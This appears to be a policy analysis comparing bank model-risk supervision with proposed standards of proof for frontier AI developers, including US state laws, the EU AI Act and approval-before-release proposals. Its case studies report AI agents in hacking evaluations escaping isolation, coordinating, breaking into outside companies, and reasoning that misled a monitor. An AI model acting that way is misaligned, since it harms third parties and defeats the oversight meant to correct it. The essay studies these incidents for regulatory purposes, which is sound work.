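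The new text is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It lets each bank adapt its methods to its own risks and sets no enforceable standards. Examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank can therefore skip a recommended check without penalty unless an examiner can connect the omission to such a violation or practice.

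The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, as "novel and rapidly evolving". For these, it says only that a bank's existing risk management should guide its choice of controls. It still covers statistical formulas and older kinds of AI, so it applies to a system that estimates from past loans whether an applicant will repay, but not to a language model that reads loan applications and recommends decisions.

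The OCC filled part of this gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework that helps examiners evaluate banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", which includes generative and agentic AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) has sections on testing, independent challenge and extensions of model risk management. It creates no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, and banks need not use it to assess themselves.

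Under the framework, examiners consider what a system can do as well as how advanced it is. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) cites the OCC's example of a simple rule-following agent that can start payments, which may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps employees write drafts. This approach is sensible, since a bank can correct a bad draft more easily than it can recover a payment. The four illustrative risk tiers run from tools under full human control to systems that act partly or fully on their own and could do serious harm to customers or the bank. But classifying a system by the damage it could do doesn't show how often it will fail, and the framework doesn't prescribe a fixed set of controls for each tier.

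Supervisors are still gathering the facts they would need for a firmer standard. The three agencies have asked banks how they limit AI agents, record the agents' decisions and shut them down, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has also asked for public comment on its examinations of banks' computer systems, including how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of a new technology from a properly controlled experiment.

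## AI developers' practices held against the bank standard

If a supervisor could examine AI developers as the OCC examines national banks, she would assess how each company conducts itself. She would therefore need to know which practices count as prudent and whose losses count as harm, but she would not need a controlled trial or a validated model of AI behavior.

### What developers agree on

Frontier AI developers began publishing safety policies only in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies and counts how many include each of nine elements.

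| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Set times for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

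An examiner could reasonably treat safeguards and weight security as generally accepted practices. A developer that released a powerful model without safeguards would depart from what all twelve companies say they do. The examiner would find it harder to fault a developer that refused to set conditions for halting development, since four of the twelve have none.

The counts also overstate how much the companies agree. OpenAI's main biological threshold depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A model that helps novices a great deal, but no more than rival models already do, would cross OpenAI's threshold but arguably not Meta's. The companies' policies also cover different dangers. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation, which is not among OpenAI's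 tracked categories.

All twelve companies provide for changing their policies, and METR's count uses a 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Goals are useful, but an examiner has less to enforce when a company replaces a condition with a goal. She can check whether a company halted when it said it would, but she can hardly call it imprudent for missing an ambitious target.

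A written policy also doesn't show whether the company follows it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic failed for eleven months to run its biological-weapons classifiers on conversations between its models and contractors.

The largest gap is containment during testing, which none of METR's nine elements covers. Seven policies promise to draw out a model's full ability, which can mean switching off the safeguards that protect the public from it. Before July 2026, an examiner reviewing such tests would have had to borrow standards from ordinary computer security, as bank examiners do when they criticize outdated software.

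Anthropic has since written down some of the missing standards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks outside groups that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor it while it works. Bank examiners may not demand best practice, and one company's list is not yet a generally accepted standard. It could become one if the groups that test models for several developers use it with all of them.

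### Harm to people outside the company

The other half of the bank test concerns damage to the bank's finances or to the deposit insurance fund. This wording would miss most of the harm that an AI developer could do. Suppose an AI test goes wrong and does $50 million of damage to strangers. Even if the developer had to pay for all of it, the bill would be 5 percent of capital for a company with $1 billion and 0.05 percent for one with $100 billion. The richest developers could do the most damage before an examiner could call it material. No insurance fund covers the victims either, so no agency has its own money at stake.

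An AI version of the test would have to count outsiders' losses directly. It could define an unsafe practice as one that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent development and has materially harmed people outside the company. The definition would also cover an imprudent practice that would be likely to harm them or expose them to a material risk of severe loss if it continued. Whether harm is material would depend on its size, not the company's.

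The words about risk matter most for catastrophes. Suppose criminals have a 0.1 percent chance each year of stealing a model and doing $100 billion of damage with it, and weak security raises that chance to 1 percent. The damage is still unlikely, but weak security adds $900 million a year to the expected losses, and outsiders already bear that risk. The examiner would need evidence for both percentages, however. If nobody has ever committed such a crime, she would have little to offer except expert judgment, and the company's experts would probably disagree with hers.

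### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents running on its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied on isolation to keep the tests safe, but the agents got around it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

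OpenAI's technical report gives the dates of the earlier warnings, so it is possible to assess what an examiner could have shown at each point. The lower bar in the table is for a matter requiring attention, and the higher bar is for an unsafe or unsound practice.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff had found | Lower bar | Higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and some agents reaching the internet without permission | Arguable | Not met |
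| June 27 | Agents in a hacking test moving through the internal network | Met | Doubtful |
| July 5 | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Met | Arguable |
| July 20 | A probable link between the agents and the break-in at Hugging Face | Met | Met |

On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to a hacking evaluation. On-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. An examiner could have met the lower standard with these facts alone. OpenAI had told the agents to break into software and had removed safeguards, and the agents were defeating the isolation that was supposed to make this acceptable. Letting them continue was imprudent by the ordinary standards of computer security, and harm to outsiders was reasonably foreseeable.

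The higher standard would have been much harder to meet. After the discovery on July 5, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed the tests on July 7. OpenAI could have argued that it had ended the unsafe practice. On July 6, an examiner could have correctly predicted that the agents would break into another company within a week, but she could hardly have proved that this was more likely than not.

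She would have had a better case if she had argued that restarting the tests exposed outsiders to a material risk, whether or not a break-in was likely. Agents had gotten around the isolation in both May and June, and OpenAI did not run its monitors of its models' written reasoning on these tests.

The examiner would have had to read the logs herself to make her case. When OpenAI investigated later, it found that agents had been using other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as May. The leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance, so she would have missed the best evidence if she had relied on their account.

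After the break-in, she would not have needed to estimate a probability, because the agents had already run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An AI rule would have to specify whether losing control of servers counts as material harm when the financial loss is small. Such a loss of control should count, because at a hospital or a power company it could kill people.

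The evidence of imprudence is also strong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, and it says that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That claim should be discounted somewhat because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behavior. A proper validation would use an incident that the monitors' designers had not seen.

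OpenAI could also have checked the test itself. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of those 198 may have been impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026.

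No alarm had sounded in these tests, so an examiner would have had less evidence than at OpenAI. She could have shown that Anthropic relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and that it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests were over. Under the bank rule, these weaknesses might have led to no more than a supervisory observation, which a company may ignore.

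The examiner would have found the open connection with a simple check, such as trying to reach an outside website from inside the exercise. She could then have cited a model with orders to attack, no stated limits on where it could look, and a route to real targets. Those facts meet the lower standard. They also support the commenters who told the bank agencies that weak procedures are an early sign of serious harm.

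Whether an examiner could have met the higher bar depends on whether the practice is a single test run or the whole testing program. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, of which six led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Any single run was very unlikely to hurt anyone. But if runs fail independently at that rate, the chance of at least one break-in over the whole program is 1 − e⁻⁶, or more than 99 percent. The bank rule lets examiners consider several acts together, and AI examiners should do the same. An examiner would still have had difficulty making this case earlier, because nobody knew the failure rate until Anthropic counted the break-ins.

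The known damage was smaller than at Hugging Face. In the case Anthropic considers most serious, the models obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An examiner might have struggled to call this damage material, but she could easily have shown that Anthropic was slow to notice. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, pointed out in a letter that the April incident went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught these cases. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and a bank that took that long to discover missing money would have trouble defending its controls as prudent.

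### Comparing predictions with incidents

Under the bank standard, a developer's evaluations would serve as evidence of sound management and would not have to prove that a model is safe. An examiner would ask whether the company had tested for the right dangers and whether independent people had checked the tests. The examiner would also compare the test results with what happened later, as banks do when they backtest their models.

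Anthropic's evaluations failed this comparison. The company concedes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted bounds. It has since built one on a simulated internet. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

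These figures suggest that the newer models would cause fewer incidents in similar conditions, which later experience could confirm or refute. They are less useful as estimates of absolute risk, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and the newer models did severe harm only after correctly stating that the scenario was fake.

A proper backtest requires a developer to state its prediction as a number before release. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in August 2026, from "very low" to "low". An examiner could not backtest such a rating, because nobody has said how many incidents would contradict it.

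Suppose Anthropic had instead predicted no more than one break-in per 100,000 runs of its hacking tests, or about 1.4 in the 141,006 runs it first reviewed. If the true rate were one in 100,000 and runs were independent, the chance of six or more break-ins would be about 0.3 percent, so an examiner could reject the prediction. But four of the six runs attacked the same company in the same exercise. If she counted those four as one incident, there would be three incidents in total. The chance of three or more would be about 17 percent, too high for her to reject the prediction. AI failures cluster as trading losses do in a crisis, so a developer has to decide in advance how it will count them.

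The count also has to be complete. A bank's trading losses appear in its accounts, but a developer may never learn of a break-in. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search and then scanned about 481 million transcripts for others. Automated monitors can miss incidents too. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation. The monitor flagged about half when that reasoning was removed. A model that misleads its monitors would therefore have a safety record that omits some of its incidents.

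According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. The logs would give an examiner the data for a backtest, and independent investigators would be less inclined to accept a convenient explanation. On July 30 Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer study, it concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that Anthropic had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

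### Outside evaluators inside the company

A bank's validators need expertise, independence and enough standing to have errors corrected. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had the expertise. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment, but their experiments used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

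The investigators' independence had limits. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, June 26 to July 13, and could remove nonpublic information from their report. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the work, lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing them among the questions left out, and a bank examiner would have wanted to start with those. Unlike bank examiners, the investigators also needed an invitation. METR admits that, while editing, it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future, but it stands by its conclusions.

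In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators in November. Anthropic has an agreement for METR to investigate four incidents at Anthropic, initially for eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. METR has broader access than it had at OpenAI in the summer, but the purpose of the investigation is to explain past failures.

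An evaluator who saw security alerts as they arrived could have challenged the June 27 decision. She might well have persuaded OpenAI to stop the test, but she could not have ordered it to. To do an examiner's job, embedded evaluators would need to choose what they inspect, and they would need to report to an authority that could compel the company to act. Otherwise they are closer to a bank's own validators, whose influence depends on whether management listens.

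### Prudent companies and dangerous models

The best argument for the bank standard is that a supervisor could apply it now. On June 27, she would have needed only a security alert and a record of what the staff decided. She could also have ordered better containment without banning the model.

Some of the companies' new rules would be easy for an examiner to check. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An examiner could pull the last ten severe alerts and see whether staff followed this rule. Investigators without this kind of access tend to start work after the damage is done. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, more than a month after the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

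The main weakness of the bank standard is that an AI developer could follow every accepted practice and still release a model with a danger that no existing evaluation can detect. The examiner would have no grounds to object, whereas under the safety clauses of drug law the missing evidence would count against the developer. Even at OpenAI, not every failure was careless, since the company had tested its isolation before the incident and the agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws.

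Banking can tolerate this weakness because an insurance fund repays depositors and supervisors learn from each failure, but some AI failures may be impossible to repair. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning and might be the last one we get. Backtesting improves a supervisor's judgment only if people can recover from the failures it counts.

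Changing the required probability would solve part of the problem. Suppose pausing a hacking test for a week costs a developer $1 million and a break-in would do $10 million of harm. By the formula for the required strength of proof, the test should continue only if the chance that it is safe exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent. A supervisor should therefore be able to pause it once the chance of a break-in reaches about 9 percent, well below "likely". Under the bank rule, she could at most issue a formal criticism at that point, and she could not enforce it without meeting the higher standard.

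An AI rule could allow a short, binding pause under the lower standard of proof whenever stopping would cause little disruption and the possible harm is severe. That power would have covered the test OpenAI allowed to continue on June 27. It would not help with a model that showed no sign of danger before release.

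## Standards of proof in AI laws, proposals and company policies

No American statute requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. California came closest in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It originally required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Amendments that August replaced this with "reasonable care", which is a weaker standard and also a different kind of standard. Reasonable assurance, as in reactor law, means confidence in the model itself, while reasonable care means that the company behaved as a careful company would. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

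Later bills lost similar wording. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act has no such prohibition. In California, an early draft of SB 813, a bill on AI auditors, would have required a state commission to decide whether each auditor's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final law also omits those words. CSIS observes that the state bills that passed mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed.

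### What a state has to prove

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's SB 315 begin a year later. All three laws put their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must, in the words of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk.

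The table compares these laws with SB 813, the European Union's AI Act and an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. For the three state laws on developers, the claim is what the state must prove to win a penalty.

| Text | Claim | Burden | Evidence that counts | Strength | If proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | The developer broke its own framework, made a false statement, or failed to publish or report | Attorney general | No required kind | Ordinary civil standard | No penalty; otherwise up to $1 million |
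| **New York RAISE Act** | Much the same | Attorney general | No required kind | Ordinary civil standard | No penalty; otherwise up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Much the same, or the developer skipped its audit | Attorney general | No required kind, but the audit report helps | Ordinary civil standard | As in New York |
| **California SB 813** | An auditor has expertise in assessing AI risks | Auditor | Qualifications, methods and documents | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | No state designation |
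| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** | The provider has assessed and mitigated systemic risks | Largely the provider | State-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial tests | No number; the Code adds a safety margin | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal |
| **Federal order, June 2026** | None | Nobody | Early access to models, if the company offers it | None | Nothing |

The state acts name no standard of proof for penalties, so courts would presumably require a preponderance of the evidence, the same standard bank supervisors must meet. Attorneys general have less to gain by meeting it. A bank supervisor who proves an unsafe practice can order the bank to stop, whereas an attorney general can collect at most $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company covered.

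She also has to prove that the company broke rules it wrote for itself, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to halt a release if its model answers more than half of a set of virology questions correctly, and another promises to "respond appropriately" to biological risks. A single test result could prove that the first developer broke its promise, but it would be hard to prove that the second did. New York tries to limit this problem by requiring a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while Illinois requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it.

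A company can also change its framework. Under the New York and Illinois acts, it must publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification, but the acts don't require any official to find the justification convincing. If a model crosses a threshold that would have stopped its release, the company can raise the threshold and explain why.

The three acts define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition suits rare disasters better than the "likely" harm in the new bank rule, because a 1 percent chance of an epidemic is a foreseeable and material risk even though the epidemic is unlikely. But the definition only determines which risks a framework has to address. A developer may release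 a model that poses such a risk as long as the developer follows its framework and describes the risk honestly. Even a false statement is lawful if the company made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances."

New York bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement that lists the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Illinois has a similar rule, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

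The duty to report incidents has the lowest standard of proof in these laws. In New York and Illinois, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. California allows 15 days, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A low standard makes sense here because an unnecessary report does little harm. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage, so the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have counted only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

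### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois is the only state that requires audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act.

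Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks and disclosures. In this third legal use, "substantial" means that small departures are tolerable, and does not describe the quality of evidence. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

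An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer whose model was dangerous. Suppose a company's framework requires it to ask a model 100 multiple-choice questions to test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. The auditor would check that the company asked the questions, recorded the answers and did what the framework required, but would not have to decide whether the questions could detect the danger. The NRC also presumes that compliance is enough, but it writes the rules itself, whereas the AI company writes most of the rules it has to follow.

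An outside auditor comparing a company's promises with its records could still catch a lapse like Anthropic's failure to run its classifiers on contractors' conversations, and the attorney general could use the auditor's report as evidence. But the company may redact trade secrets and security details from the copy it sends her, so she may have to sue to see all the findings.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but auditors have not yet agreed on how to audit the safety of frontier AI. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence.

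California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, could supply some of the missing standards. By January 1, 2028, the day Illinois's audits begin, a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consult existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessment, but the law does not require any developer to hire an assessor.

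Under SB 813, if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This rule is sensible because developers would have a reason to look for the most lenient auditor if audits were conclusive, and because it lets a jury give a careful audit more weight than a careless one.

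### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on the company. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". A provider that disagrees must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level".

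The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not follow an approved code or standard must demonstrate adequate compliance another way. Signatories decide in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable and go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin to account for the limits of their evaluations. For example, a company that considers a five-point rise in novices' success unacceptable should not release a model whose measured rise is 4.9 points, because the true rise could easily be a tenth of a point higher.

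This comes closer to the reactor standard than any of the state laws do, because the company has to make a claim about the model itself and allow for error in its evidence. But the Code sets no confidence level or required margin, and the company is the first to judge whether the model's risks are acceptable. It must send the Commission a report on the model by the time of release, but it does not have to wait for approval.

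The Commission can act afterward, and it gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. If its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can request further safeguards. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. A serious concern can arise well before harm becomes likely, so this power could help with improbable disasters that the American bank rule would miss.

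CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any state law. The EU rules are also stricter, and someone might want to copy their scope without their strictness, or the reverse.

### The federal government

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by June 2026, when CSIS's comparison ends. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deploying their most advanced systems. Companies that deployed without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no score that a model has to reach.

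The White House considered a stronger standard after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that officials were studying a process under which models with serious security implications would reach the public "after they've been proven safe". This would have put the burden of proof on developers, but Hassett did not specify what evidence would be enough. The order that Trump signed in June instead invited companies to give the government early access to their models.

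The government has also intervened without any published standard. On June 12 it used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, developers face a veto like the FDA's but can't find out what evidence they would need to avoid it.

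### Proposals for approval before release

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that a federal agency should be able to keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective, as the FDA does with drugs. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, applied the idea to general-purpose models in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended that developers bear the burden of proof and that regulators review their evidence at several points before and after release.

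In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, emphasized that the FDA's control over market entry makes companies produce information that would not otherwise exist. No drug company would spend $100 million on a trial if it could sell the drug without one. Similarly, AI developers probably wouldn't run large uplift trials if they could release their models without them, and few have run such trials on their own models.

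Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, is more doubtful. His preliminary draft *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines approval regulation as a veto over new products combined with mandatory experiments that inform the veto. He argues that this works for drugs because three things are usually true.

A drug is a particular molecule, so regulators can identify the product. But an AI model changes with further training, and other companies may build it into their own products.

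They can also identify the company and observe its experiments. This is fairly easy while only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, but it would become much harder if thousands of people could train them unnoticed.

Finally, drug reviewers know most of what could go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, so reviewers know which enzymes to measure and can estimate the chance of damage. AI developers may face what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to the possible harms or even list them all. Carpenter suggests that imagining new scenarios may then matter at least as much as estimating the probabilities of familiar ones.

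He still thinks governments could try parts of approval regulation without creating a new FDA, since AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields and regulators would learn from the trials. He later developed the argument with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which reached a similar conclusion. He also points out in his draft that a drug company behaves well partly because it will soon need approval for its next product. This advantage should carry over to AI, since AI developers release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs.

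*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set by a regulator. Its example limits are a 1 in 100,000 chance of an AI-enabled biological weapon that causes a major global security risk, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an economic shock for which society has not prepared. Developers could submit evidence about a model's behavior, internal workings and training, and about their own security and emergency plans.

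Wasil and colleagues proposed a demanding test for evidence about a model's internal workings. An examiner would prepare perhaps 100 models, some trained to follow instructions only when they infer that someone is watching. All would behave identically in the cases tested, and the developer would have to identify the deceptive ones by examining their internal activity. A developer that passed in many settings would have some basis for claiming that it could detect deception in its own model. But Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

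A limit of 1 in 100,000 must also specify what it applies to. If ten developers each release four models a year, a limit on each model would allow a total risk of about 1 in 2,500 a year, while a yearly limit on each developer would allow about 1 in 10,000. Either way, the regulator would have to decide how confident it must be that the risk is below the limit.

ARI's plan is closer to bank supervision. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. Resident examiners, modeled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks, would separately check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors might eventually help with the first check, but the government would always do the second. This would correct the main weakness of Illinois's audits.

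The burden of proof would depend on the kind of danger. If the regulator and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute, so doubt would count against the developer. For a danger that the standards did not cover, senior officials could order an immediate halt, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court could uphold the order only if there was "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm".

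ARI does not specify which meaning of "substantial evidence" it intends. The meaning in drug law requires controlled investigations, which nobody could complete within 72 hours, so it would make the power useless. Under the meaning courts use, the government could win with evidence too weak to meet the preponderance standard. Such evidence may be enough for a short halt, but it is a weak basis for a long one, and the statute should say so.

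### Bans and incumbents

The most common objection to requiring proof of safety before release is that it would amount to a ban. If nobody can show that a frontier model is safe, the requirement would block every new model, including those that would have sped up medical research. Carpenter notes that libertarian writers quickly opposed the idea of an FDA for AI, and that some critics would instead rely on lawsuits after harm occurs.

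One reply is that a high standard of proof and a deadline, like the one Congress set for existing drugs in 1962, encourage companies to produce the evidence. Economic models of approval also predict that a company will run more experiments when the regulator's standard is higher than its own. This reply works for claims that developers already know how to test, such as whether a filter reduces the help a novice gets, but not for the claim that a model will never cause a catastrophe, because developers have no method for showing that and a deadline doesn't give them one. A legislature that requires proof of such a claim should admit that it is imposing a moratorium and argue that the possible loss is large enough to justify one.

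Lawsuits after the fact are a poor substitute for proof of safety beforehand when the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. A developer with $10 billion in assets that caused $1 trillion in damage could pay for at most 1 percent of it.

Another objection is that strict standards protect large companies from competition. An uplift trial with 600 people costs $7.5 million, which is 1.5 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million and 75 percent for one that brings in $10 million. Carpenter's argument that approval works best when there are few producers makes this more worrying, because a regulator might come to prefer a concentrated industry.

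AI laws and proposals usually exempt smaller companies. The state laws do so by revenue, and ARI would cover only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training. This protects competition but sacrifices some safety, since a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. Under New York's law, a company with $400 million in revenue could train the most capable model in the world without writing a safety framework, although it would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that rules limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

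It would be better to exempt small companies from the cost but not from the test. A government could run the trials itself and charge each developer according to its revenue. New York and Illinois already make large developers share the cost of administering their AI laws.

### Dangers that a company cannot rule out

Some developers' own policies are stricter than the state laws in one respect. These policies set a threshold for a dangerous ability and treat a model as having crossed it unless the developer can rule this out.

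OpenAI applied this rule to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released on February 5, 2026. Its policy has two main levels of risk. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. According to the model's system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out.

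OpenAI applied the rule at the higher level six months later. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, Reuters reported. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. Two days later, the company began a limited release with safeguards that make the public version refuse advanced hacking requests.

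Anthropic reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse. The company had not determined that the model crossed its threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule that out, the way it had for earlier models.

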